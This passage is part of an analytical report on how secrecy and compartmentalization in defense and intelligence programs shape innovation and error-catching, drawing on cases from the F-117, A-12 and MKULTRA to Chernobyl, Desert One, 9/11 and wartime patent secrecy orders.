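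Secrecy may therefore have helped mainly by keeping away the people who would have insisted on those controls. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"*, an insider recalls small offices on both sides, regular meetings and minimal formal reporting, all "built on trust and commitment". Congress or the Pentagon could grant an open project the same freedom, but they would have to do so knowingly and keep to it when something went wrong.

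Lockheed also limited how much it had to invent. It flew the Have Blue prototypes first. For the F-117 it took the engines from the Navy's F/A-18, the navigation system from the B-52 and the flight-control computers from the F-16, so its engineers could concentrate on defeating radar.

The B-2 stealth bomber was developed under even stricter secrecy than the F-117, but not as quickly. Northrop won the contract in 1981 and needed many thousands of employees, all of whom had to be cleared. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost, not counting losses that are harder to price. Classification also put a barrier between designers and builders, although he credits constant contact between them with much of the success of stealth at both companies. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) puts the program's total cost at $44.7 billion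 for 20 aircraft. If the 15 percent applied to the whole program, security cost nearly $6 billion.

Keeping the two companies apart had one technical benefit. They solved the same problem in different ways, Lockheed with flat panels and Northrop with curves, and the curves suited a long-range bomber better. But the separation was not complete. Lockheed had considered a flying wing for another stealth aircraft, and DARPA managers, who could see both companies' work, hinted to Northrop that it should think about one too. Northrop eventually used the idea on the B-2. The managers had improved the design by letting a little information pass between the companies.

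### Testing ideas without permission

Secrecy might also allow projects to start that a nervous official would otherwise have stopped. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) makes this case with a principal-agent model, in which one person (the agent) works for another (the principal) who can't see everything the agent does.

Their model has a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea that could be harmful or very useful. A pilot study would help them find out which, but it would cause political damage *k*, for example through a scandal over wasted money. Deploying the finished product would cause further political damage *c*. Whoever authorizes a step takes all the damage from it, while the other person takes only a fraction *x* because they can say the decision wasn't theirs.

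Let λ be the chance that the pilot goes well enough for the manager to approve deployment, and let *B* be the expected benefit of the product if it does. In an open agency the manager has to authorize the pilot, and refuses if

*k* > λ(*B* − *c*).

In a secretive agency the researcher can run the pilot without asking. If it succeeds, the manager will authorize deployment and take the larger share of the blame for that, so the researcher goes ahead if

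*k* < λ(*B* − *xc*).

Since *x* is less than 1, the researcher will accept a more costly pilot than the manager will. Some ideas need pilots that cost more than the manager will accept but no more than the researcher will, and only a secretive agency will test them. This is true even if the researcher and the manager have the same goals and are equally sensitive to scandal.

Suppose, for example, that the pilot has a 20 percent chance of success, *B* is 10, *c* is 5 and *x* is 0.2. The manager will authorize a pilot that costs up to 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1, while the researcher will secretly run one that costs up to 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8. If the pilot costs 1.5, the manager expects to lose 0.5 by authorizing it, and the researcher expects to gain 0.3 by running it secretly. The manager does best if the researcher runs it secretly, with an expected gain of 1 from the product minus 0.3 for a share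 of the pilot's cost, or 0.7.

A manager in this position has a good reason not to ask questions, because a manager who looked into the pilot would have to either shut it down or accept full responsibility for it. Both are worse for the manager than not knowing. Joseph and Poznansky show that the manager may choose not to monitor the researcher even when monitoring is free and perfectly accurate. They expect secretive agencies to reject a larger share of the ideas they test than open ones do, and occasionally to produce a radical success that an open agency would miss.

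The model covers which projects get started, but not how fast they proceed. It requires secrecy only between a researcher and a superior, and gives no reason to hide the work from other scientists. Joseph and Poznansky say that even secretive agencies may benefit from sharing information widely once a project has advanced. With SAPs, by contrast, senior officials must approve a new program before it begins, and access limits then tend to keep colleagues out for as long as it lasts.

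The early history of stealth doesn't fit the model very well either. A crucial part of the theory came from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who published it openly in Russian. Northrop's engineers read it in an Air Force translation. According to Collier, Northrop's work on applying the theory to aircraft was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Lockheed. The Pentagon tightened secrecy only after the idea looked promising.

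### A satellite and a drug experiment

Joseph and Poznansky support their model with two CIA projects. One is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, which began as an Air Force project called WS-117L. WS-117L was classified, but its staff had to report to their superiors and to Congress. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, ruled that nobody could build even a mockup without his approval. No country had yet put a satellite in orbit. Quarles preferred proven technology and was under pressure to cut nonessential spending.

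Colonel Frederic Oder and others on the project came up with a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it was replacing WS-117L with a scientific satellite, while the CIA secretly restarted the original. The CIA's director could spend money without vouchers, which made it easier to avoid questions from Congress. President Eisenhower apparently gave his approval in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope.

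The case shows that an open chain of command can block a valuable project, but not that secrecy was the only way around it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and American officials immediately took satellites more seriously. Joseph and Poznansky treat the months after that as effectively a separate case. The Air Force might well have funded its satellite by then anyway. Eisenhower also knew about the secret version and approved it, so Oder was not running a pilot behind his ultimate superior's back. (The model allows for secrecy at other levels, and here it mostly excluded Congress.)

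The second project was MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a way to control minds. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the agency's director, put a chemist named Sidney Gottlieb in charge, with $300,000 exempt from financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge and experimented on prisoners overseas. One of the people they drugged, a civilian Army employee named Frank Olson, died nine days later in a fall from a hotel window. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter but did not formally reprimand him or stop the experiments.

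Dulles behaved much as the model predicts, which is a reason to be wary of treating secret innovation as a benefit. The formula includes only political damage to officials, not harm to the people Gottlieb drugged, so a project can satisfy both the researcher and the manager while doing far more harm than good.

The secrecy around MKULTRA made it easier to start risky experiments, but it also kept out people who might have stopped bad ones early. Key parts of the project ended only after nearly a decade, when Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use in operations. By one account, the CIA's inspector general might have ended the project in 1957 if anyone had told him about it.

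### How the A-12 reached cancellation

The Navy's A-12, a stealthy carrier-based attack aircraft, was a SAP from the beginning. (It was unrelated to the Lockheed spy plane of the same name that the CIA had flown earlier.) In January 1988 the Navy signed a development contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas that set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling. They promised a first flight in June 1990, which gave them slightly less time than Lockheed had needed for the F-117.

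| Aircraft | Development contract | First flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | November 1978 | After 31 months | 59 built |
| B-2 | 1981 | After nearly eight years | Program cut to 20 aircraft |
| A-12 | January 1988 | Promised after 29 months, expected after 56 by the time of cancellation | None completed |

All three aircraft were stealthy and all three were SAPs, so special access can't explain why one did so much better than the others.

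Several people noticed that the A-12 was in trouble. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) reports that by July 1989 a Navy cost analyst had estimated the cost at about $200 million above the ceiling. In October the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a budget decision that projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay. They withdrew it after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed.

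That December, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs. On March 26, 1990, Gaylord Christle, the Pentagon's deputy director for cost management, got access to the A-12's monthly cost reports for the first time. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, remembers that a fellow analyst in the office was read in that same day and promptly told Christle the contract was a disaster. Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. Within a day or two he concluded that development would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling and run at least a year late. (The Pentagon's research director later said that the analysis had not assessed the schedule at all.)

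Betti considered Christle knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" when it came to the A-12. Cheney heard about the estimate at two briefings, where officials presented it without much emphasis as one of the program's risks. On April 26 he told Congress that the A-12 would continue and fly early the next year. On May 31 the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies admitted that they would exceed the development ceiling by more than they could absorb.

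Cheney refused to bail out the contractors, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991. By then the Navy's estimate of the development cost had reached $7.5 billion and the first flight had slipped to September 1992, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Restricted access interfered with supervision. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the A-12 office did not send Navy headquarters a standard oversight report because the software for preparing it was on a mainframe in an uncleared building. When a Pentagon cost team visited General Dynamics in January 1990, its members had to hand over their notes for a security review. One set disappeared, and the company decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General questioned any procedure that let a contractor control the notes of the people overseeing it.

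*How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) lists secrecy as only one of four causes of the A-12's problems, along with protective Navy officials, timid Pentagon staff and overoptimistic contractors. Chester Paul Beach, the lawyer who ran the Navy's inquiry, concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had operated them properly. The program manager had full access and still replaced his own analyst's estimate with a lower one. Programs without special access also struggle. Shackelford (2021), in *From EMD to Milestone C and Beyond*, lists the C-17 transport and the KC-46 tanker, which were not secret, among struggling programs with the A-12 and B-2.

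Still, restricted access probably made things worse. For more than two years, it kept the data from an office that could compare the A-12 with other aircraft almost overnight. It also made Christle easier to ignore, because he had been denied access until then and so was new to the program. Earlier access might not have been enough, since the comptroller's staff had raised a similar warning and lost the argument, but it would have given Christle several months to defend his figures instead of a few days.

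The companies also claimed that the Navy had withheld "superior knowledge" vital to their work, by which they meant what the government had learned from earlier stealth aircraft. If they were right, keeping stealth programs apart directly harmed the A-12. The courts never settled the question, because a full trial would have exposed military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they had stood before the lawsuit. One Pentagon analyst said the two companies also withheld technology from each other that would have helped the A-12, because they were on rival teams for the Air Force's next fighter.

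### Programs nobody had counted

While the Navy was signing the A-12 contract, auditors were finding that the Pentagon could not determine how many SAPs it had. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) reported that the department had no clear definition of a SAP. No central office knew about all of them, and the department kept no complete list, for security reasons. Officials applied the criteria for new SAPs inconsistently, often justifying one by saying that the subject was sensitive without showing that normal security would be inadequate. Funding for SAPs had grown since 1980.

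Without a list, nobody could check whether two programs were doing the same work. The central SAP office and the annual reports to Congress are now meant to address this weakness.

Extra secrecy did not always bring better security, either. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) describes poor control of classified documents on a special access contract at Lockheed. The government had a security representative permanently at the plant, but GAO explained that the representative was inexperienced in information security and too busy with other duties to check the document system continuously. According to another GAO report on special access programs, the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors, had only a limited role in them. Restricting access had excluded some of the people responsible for checking security.

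Twenty years later, GAO examined the Pentagon's list of facilities and systems so important that it must plan how to protect them from attack or disaster. *Some Classified DoD Assets Are Too Secret to Protect* (2008), an article from the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, summarizes GAO's finding that the planners had left out assets covered by SAPs or by sensitive compartmented information. The Defense Intelligence Agency alone withheld a list of more than 80 assets because the planning program was not equipped to receive such information. The Pentagon agreed to include the missing assets. Until it did, the planners could not know whether they were protecting the department's most important ones.

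The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Joint Security Commission in 1993. Its 1994 report, *Redefining Security*, objected that separate special access programs (SAPs) set their own security rules. A contractor with several SAPs might have to meet several sets of requirements, and one program might not accept another's decision to admit a person or approve a building. The commission wanted common standards and a much simpler system, with one classification level and two degrees of protection. The Pentagon now has a common security manual for SAPs, but it has kept the three classification levels and the compartments.

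### Space programs

Complaints that SAPs hinder collaboration have been especially strong in military space. The Pentagon buys its satellites from private companies and wants to operate them alongside allies, and compartments make both harder.

*Over-classification* (2023), an advocacy report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, blames excessive secrecy for a wide range of problems, from bloated budgets to falling behind China, but offers few figures on delays. Its main complaints are nonetheless specific. It says over-classification has hindered or prevented work with allies on space projects, protected programs that duplicate each other, and kept out start-ups. It also says that limits on the number of people a program may admit have delayed the hiring of skilled technical staff, even when nothing was wrong with the candidates.

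The complaint about allies has a long history. Westwick notes that the United States did not tell Britain, its closest ally, about the F-117 until late 1985, two years after the aircraft entered service.

The expense of classified work is a problem for small companies. In *The Cost of Space System Classification*, James, writing as the commander of an Air Force contracting squadron, explains that a secure facility can cost up to twice as much as a standard commercial building. The company must also pay for approved safes, special communications equipment and clearances. A large contractor can spread these costs over many programs, but a new company may have to carry them for a long time with no guarantee of winning a contract.

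James also points out that consolidation since 1990 has cut the number of major aerospace contractors from 51 to 5 and satellite suppliers from 8 to 4. He lists budget cuts, low interest rates and long development times among the causes, and the number of ordinary aircraft suppliers also fell, so secrecy can't be the main reason. But the need for cleared staff and buildings makes it harder for new firms to replace those that disappeared.

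One agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, did loosen its rules. About seven years before the advocacy center's report, it realized that its images were reaching soldiers too late or were classified too highly to share with allies. American forces in Afghanistan were buying lower-resolution commercial images instead, which gave the agency an unusually strong reason to act. It had 65 classification guides, some of which contradicted each other, and merged them into one within five months. It now has to review appeals against a classification within 30 days.

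The Pentagon announced a broader change for space programs in January 2024. John Plumb, then the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, said that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had approved a new classification policy to replace one about twenty years old. The new policy set minimum classification levels for space programs and let the military services move some of them out of SAP protection, for example to ordinary Top Secret. Plumb hoped it would also make it easier to share information with allies and industry, but said the aim was not to release secrets to the public.

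Removing a compartment from a document's label lets an officer with a Top Secret clearance and a need to know read the document without waiting for a billet. This does less for other groups that compartments exclude. An ally still can't see a document marked as not releasable to foreigners, and a start-up still needs cleared employees and a secure building to work with Top Secret material.

Outsiders have little basis for judging what the policy had achieved by late 2026, because the policy memo and many of the programs it covers are classified. The clearest public sign of change is the September 2024 SAP directive, which includes a category of programs that the department means to share more widely, but the directive applies to the whole department, not just to space. The Pentagon could publish the number of space programs that have left SAP protection without describing any of them.

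## How do mistakes survive in closed programs, and what catches them?

Compartmentalization can hide a mistake in two ways. It can leave work with too few reviewers, as when the Pentagon's cost office went more than two years without seeing the A-12's cost reports. It can also split the facts that would reveal the mistake between groups, as when the chemists at Oak Ridge knew how they stored uranium and the physicists at Los Alamos knew how water affected it. A program that mistakes one of these problems for the other can spend a lot on review and still miss its errors.

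### Too few reviewers

If each reviewer independently has a probability *q* of catching an error, the chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is 0.1, three reviewers all miss the error 73% of the time, and 30 reviewers all miss it 4% of the time.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch errors independently. Suppose instead that half of all errors are fairly easy to spot, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of catching one. The other half come from an assumption everyone in the field shares, so nobody catches them. The average reviewer still catches 10% of errors, but errors escape three reviewers 76% of the time and 30 reviewers 50% of the time. Beyond the first dozen or so, extra reviewers with the same training add very little.

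Los Alamos made this kind of error in its Castle Bravo test of March 1954. Its physicists expected the hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Many physicists with clearance could have questioned this assumption, but they all shared it.

### Divided facts

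Now suppose that an error is visible only to someone who knows both compartment A and compartment B. If a program has 15 reviewers in A, 15 in B and nobody in both, the reviewers will always miss the error, and 300 reviewers divided the same way would miss it too. If officials read three of the original reviewers into both compartments, the chance of missing it falls to 73%.

Officials might hope to avoid this by letting the two groups talk to each other. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how well people pool what they know when nothing stops them. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The psychologists wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, the other two each had four good and four bad, and the remaining facts were neutral.

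In 18 groups, every member read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read only part of the material, although every fact went to at least one member. Each person saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The members could have put all the facts together by telling each other what they had read, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

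The experimenters had warned the students that other members might have different information, but discussion still tended to strengthen the first impression. In the groups whose material favored candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterward. Only seven of the groups with divided facts chose A, and each had at least two members who had favored A from the start.

Probability is part of the explanation. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer.

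Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. They found that groups often fail to share members' specialist information, as *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes. They also found that when the facts were divided among members, groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups.

Other experiments suggest what helps. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed. Stasser and Stewart, in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, found that groups of students solving a murder mystery did better if they believed the clues were sufficient to solve it. This is encouraging for engineers, whose questions often have a provable answer. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition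 and decision making*, found that when clues were divided, groups containing people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers. Compartmentalized programs may miss this benefit because they tend to keep people in different compartments from getting to know each other.

All of these groups could speak freely, so the experiments show how much of the problem may remain after a program relaxes its rules.

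### The Iran hostage rescue

On April 24, 1980, eight American helicopters took off from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to help rescue hostages from the US embassy in Tehran. They were to refuel at Desert One, a site in the Iranian desert, and the plan required at least six working helicopters there. Two dropped out on the way and a third arrived with a hydraulic failure, so the commander called off the mission. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

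The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) sets out the findings of six senior officers, led by Admiral James Holloway, who investigated the mission. The planners had considered asking a few experienced outsiders to review the plan, but reviewed it themselves to limit the number of people who knew about it. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, heard three briefings without the staff who would normally have scrutinized the plan. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody gave the Chiefs a final written version to study.

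The problem here was almost entirely a shortage of reviewers. Reviewers might well have questioned the number of helicopters. Holloway's group thought that planners without security constraints would probably have asked for at least ten, and the *Nimitz* had room for them.

The helicopter crews also lacked several facts that other people knew.

| What the crews did not know | Who knew it | Why it did not reach them |
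|---|---|---|
| Clouds of suspended dust were a known hazard in the region | The mission's weather team | Planners kept forecasters and pilots apart |
| The weather at Desert One was clear | The crew of the lead transport plane | Strict limits on radio use |
| Warnings of a cracked rotor blade had always been false in this model | Navy repair staff | Nobody researched the question for them |

Only the dust problem is clearly a case of compartmentalization. Since December 1979 the planners had had access to data on how often dust hung in the air, by place and month. But the forecasters had no direct contact with the pilots. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites, so the pilots could not question the forecasters about it. The pilots later said that nobody had told them about the dust.

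One pilot with failing instruments turned back about 25 minutes before he would have flown out of the dust. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather ahead was clear, and his would have been the sixth working helicopter. Commanders had restricted radio use to hide the aircraft from Iranian listeners, which is secrecy from an enemy rather than compartmentalization.

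The first crew to drop out had landed after a cockpit warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. The Navy had never found such a crack in this model in more than 38,000 flying hours, and the manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that a cracked blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots. The planners could have obtained these figures, and the same warning had come up in training. Holloway's group thought that an established squadron with a permanent staff might have investigated the warning.

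The group thought that meetings between pilots and forecasters probably wouldn't have changed the outcome that night, although pilots who understood the dust might have turned back early and left the option of another attempt. Radvanyi's later military study, *Operation Eagle Claw*, also lists excessive secrecy as one problem among several, including command and equipment. Secrecy did preserve surprise until after the aircraft had left Iran. Holloway's group wanted the military to keep a strict need-to-know rule, but to base it on "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure".

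### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous properties. Under some conditions, the chain reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. An emergency shutdown could also cause a power surge, because the control rods had graphite sections attached below them. If operators had pulled the rods all the way out, dropping them back in pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there.

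The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the nuclear agency's safety advisers that reprints two Soviet inquiries, describes earlier warnings about both. In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant destroyed a fuel channel. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but the responsible ministry's commission understood that the reactor's design was the cause and in 1976 recommended work on a better shutdown system. One of the Soviet inquiries found that the people in charge of operating RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

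The operators were given a rule without the reason for it. After 1975 they had to shut the reactor down if its "reactivity margin", roughly the braking power still in the core, measured in control rods, fell below 15. According to a Chernobyl operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff there and at similar plants thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core. The margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. Calculations after the accident showed that a shutdown slowed the reaction strongly with a margin of 30 rods, but sped it up for the first eight seconds with a margin of seven. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

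This is a clear case of divided facts, though it isn't certain how much the designers understood. The Soviet inquiry says in one place that the designers realized the full danger and did not tell the operators, and in another that they were evidently not sufficiently aware of it.

Secrecy explains much less about the flaw in the rods. Engineers found it in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The chief designer's organization told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit. Many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The reviewer formula assumes that somebody fixes an error once a reviewer catches it, but in this case nobody did.

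The IAEA's advisers also blamed a weak regulator, a poor safety culture and the operators. The staff had planned to run their test at 700 megawatts but ran it at 200, with the margin below the limit.

At a conference in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put nearly all the blame on the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. This account shaped the IAEA's first report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But they did release data on the rods and the state of the core. Some foreign analysts struggled to reproduce the surge from these figures and looked for another cause. They suggested that the shutdown itself had contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The analysts had found the flaw within about a year of getting the data, without access to the design files.

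### The Soviet bioweapons program

The Soviet bioweapons program had to hide its existence as well as its results, because a 1972 treaty banned such weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the program included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants. These worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization.

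Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that hiding a program restricts the spread of knowledge within it, much of which consists of skills that people learn by working together. In her later book of the same title, she judges programs by how well they create and pass on knowledge, and she subtitles the chapter on the Soviet Union "Failed Integration". She argues that managing a program to avoid detection conflicts with managing it to produce knowledge.

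Dividing skills can do more harm than dividing facts. A physicist can explain a fact in an afternoon, but a technician may need months beside a colleague to learn how to grow a difficult microbe reliably. If a plant receives only written instructions and its product fails, the staff can't easily tell whether the instructions are wrong or their technique is.

Compartmentalization is harder to separate from other causes here than in the other two cases. Until the mid-1960s, Soviet leaders had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and this set back Soviet biology generally. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes scientists falsifying results, and political pressure probably caused this at least as much as secrecy did. A program can also be badly integrated without being covert. A scholars' roundtable at ISSF, an online forum on international security, attributes the weakness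 of the American bioweapons program, which ended before the treaty took effect, to poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low priority.

Her argument is stronger because she finds similar obstacles in programs as different as South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. They had little in common with Soviet bureaucracy except the need to hide. But a comparison of a few cases can't show how much of the Soviet program's trouble came from compartmentalization.

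The best-known accident in the Soviet biological weapons program happened in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that workers on one shift removed a clogged filter without noting the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machines without a filter. On his account, the accident could have happened without compartmentalization.

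### Classified journals and conferences

American weapons scientists dealt with the shortage of reviewers by setting up their own classified scientific community in the national laboratories. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes its secret conferences, secret publications and committees that shared members. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* reports that intelligence agencies similarly created a classified cybersecurity journal in 2013, because researchers who do secret work cannot take full advantage of normal peer review.

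At the invented leak rate from the earlier illustration, going from three reviewers to 30 in one compartment adds 0.027 leaks a year, or about one every 37 years. In the best case, where reviewers are independent, they would also catch nearly every error in the compartment. That looks worthwhile for most kinds of research. Admitting the 27 added reviewers to all ten compartments would add 0.27 exposed compartments a year to the 1.18 already exposed in the divided project. A journal also collects many results in one archive, which a system administrator could copy.

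Journals are less useful for catching mistakes when the relevant facts are split between compartments. A paper that draws on two compartments carries both labels, so only people cleared for both can read it. The papers most likely to reveal an error that spans compartments therefore have the fewest readers. Committees with overlapping membership are more useful, because a member who has heard from both compartments can notice a conflict or ask for the right people to meet.

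It is hard to tell how well any of this works. A 2023 editorial, also titled *Secret Science*, points out that few historians have security clearances and that those who do are restricted in what they can publish. Nobody outside the closed programs can compare the error rates of classified and open journals.

### Rival laboratories

Reviewers who work together may share blind spots, which is one argument for having two laboratories. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its supporters, including Edward Teller, thought Los Alamos needed competition. Scientists at each laboratory had the knowledge to criticize the other's designs and a professional reason to do it.

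Livermore's X-ray laser shows how this can help. Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* recounts that the laboratory tested a device called Excalibur underground in December 1983. It was meant to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles. Teller told the White House science adviser that the project was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, considered this misleading, but the laboratory's director stopped him from sending a correction. Physicists at Los Alamos and others later argued that the measuring instruments had produced part of the promising signal.

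Woodruff had full access, so the problem inside Livermore was his director's authority, which did not extend to Los Alamos. Competition may also have made the problem worse, since laboratories competing for money have a reason to exaggerate.

A rival team increases the risk of leaks more than a panel of reviewers does because it needs nearly everything the first team knows. In the illustration, about 98 people work in each compartment. Adding a second team of the same size would raise the expected number of leaks from that compartment from about 0.1 to 0.2 a year. The government also has to pay for both teams and decide how much they may tell each other. Teams that share everything from the start may come to think alike, but they can't check each other's work without sharing something. One solution is to let them design separately and exchange results afterward.

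### Cleared outsiders

A cheaper option is to share secrets with people who work elsewhere. JASON, a group of a few dozen mostly academic scientists, began advising the US government in 1960. Many members have held high clearances, and they have typically spent part of each summer studying technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies.

In 2008 intelligence officials asked JASON whether an adversary could use high-frequency gravitational waves for purposes such as communication or imaging. The group found that the proposals rested on a fundamental misunderstanding of the physics and posed no threat. It advised the government to get independent scientific reviews of such claims. Any competent physicist could have caught this error, but the officials had lacked a reviewer. Officials can also read JASON members into more than one compartment for a study, so the members can find errors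 between compartments.

Advisers who do this often learn secrets from many programs, perhaps a dozen, and they spend most of the year on campuses where almost nobody has a clearance. An agency can reduce the risk of leaks by giving them access only to what a particular study requires, but then it has to guess in advance which facts will matter.

Outside advisers are useful only if the agency doesn't control their views. In 2002 DARPA stopped funding JASON after the group refused to accept members DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office later took over the funding. Holloway's group had wanted a permanent panel of five to seven senior officers to review secret operations. The panel would have supplied the missing reviewers, but officers with similar careers might have shared the planners' assumptions.

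### Sharing after 2001

The 9/11 Commission found facts divided between agencies on a much larger scale. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the American warship USS *Cole* would have wanted to find both men, but the FBI did not begin searching for them until late August 2001. On September 11 the two men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

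Compartments were only part of the reason. Officials also misunderstood legal limits on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators, and some didn't realize what their information meant to someone else. In its 2004 report, the commission called for a culture of "need-to-share", arguing that need-to-know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Congress responded that year by creating a Director of National Intelligence and ordering agencies to build common systems for sharing information about terrorism.

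Wider access did not guarantee that anyone would combine the facts. On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria about him, and intelligence agencies had separate reports of a plot in Yemen. A White House review found that analysts had access to the relevant information but had not put it together. The students in the hidden-profile experiments similarly failed to combine the information their groups held.

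The new openness also increased how much one person could take. The State Department had made many of its diplomatic cables available on the military's SIPRNet. Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. After WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November 2010, the department cut off SIPRNet users' access to its cable database. The Pentagon restricted copying to discs and portable drives, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats.

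These measures affect error-catching differently. Closing the database took the cables away from every analyst who might have noticed something in them. Closer monitoring and limits on copying let analysts keep reading but make it harder for one of them to take the whole collection. Both offer less protection against a spy like Klaus Fuchs, who could remember what he had read.

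## How much does restricted sharing slow research where it has been measured?

The evidence on how much restricted sharing slows research is indirect, because no researcher has taken two matching secret programs, compartmentalized one at random, and compared how fast they progressed. Economists have studied what happened when the US government kept inventions secret, when a company put conditions on the use of laboratory mice, and when the Census Bureau let outsiders analyze confidential records one project at a time. In one experiment, only some competitors could see each other's unfinished code. Sociologists and philosophers have also built models in which less communication sometimes leads to better answers.

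These studies mostly count patents, papers or citations, and hardly any measured time. A 40% drop in citations doesn't mean a field took 40% longer to make an advance. But most of the studies have a comparison group, which the claims about delays from the 1940s lack.

### Inventions the government hid

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25, for inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, it canceled nearly all the remaining orders. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass cancellation to measure how secrecy affects later invention.

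Gross compared patent applications kept secret for long periods with those kept secret for short ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been misleading. An application from 1940 could stay secret for years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for months. Gross measured how often later patents cited each group, relative to ordinary patents of the same type and year.

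For firms outside the government's wartime research program, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The 1945 inventions received about 1.65 times as many citations in total, so the longer secrecy of the 1940 inventions was associated with a loss of about 39%. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Engineers did return to the hidden ideas, but Gross describes a generation of follow-on inventions as lost.

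Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected technology, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and firms without a government customer. Gross also searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

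The orders did keep secrets. New technical words from the titles of hidden patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945.

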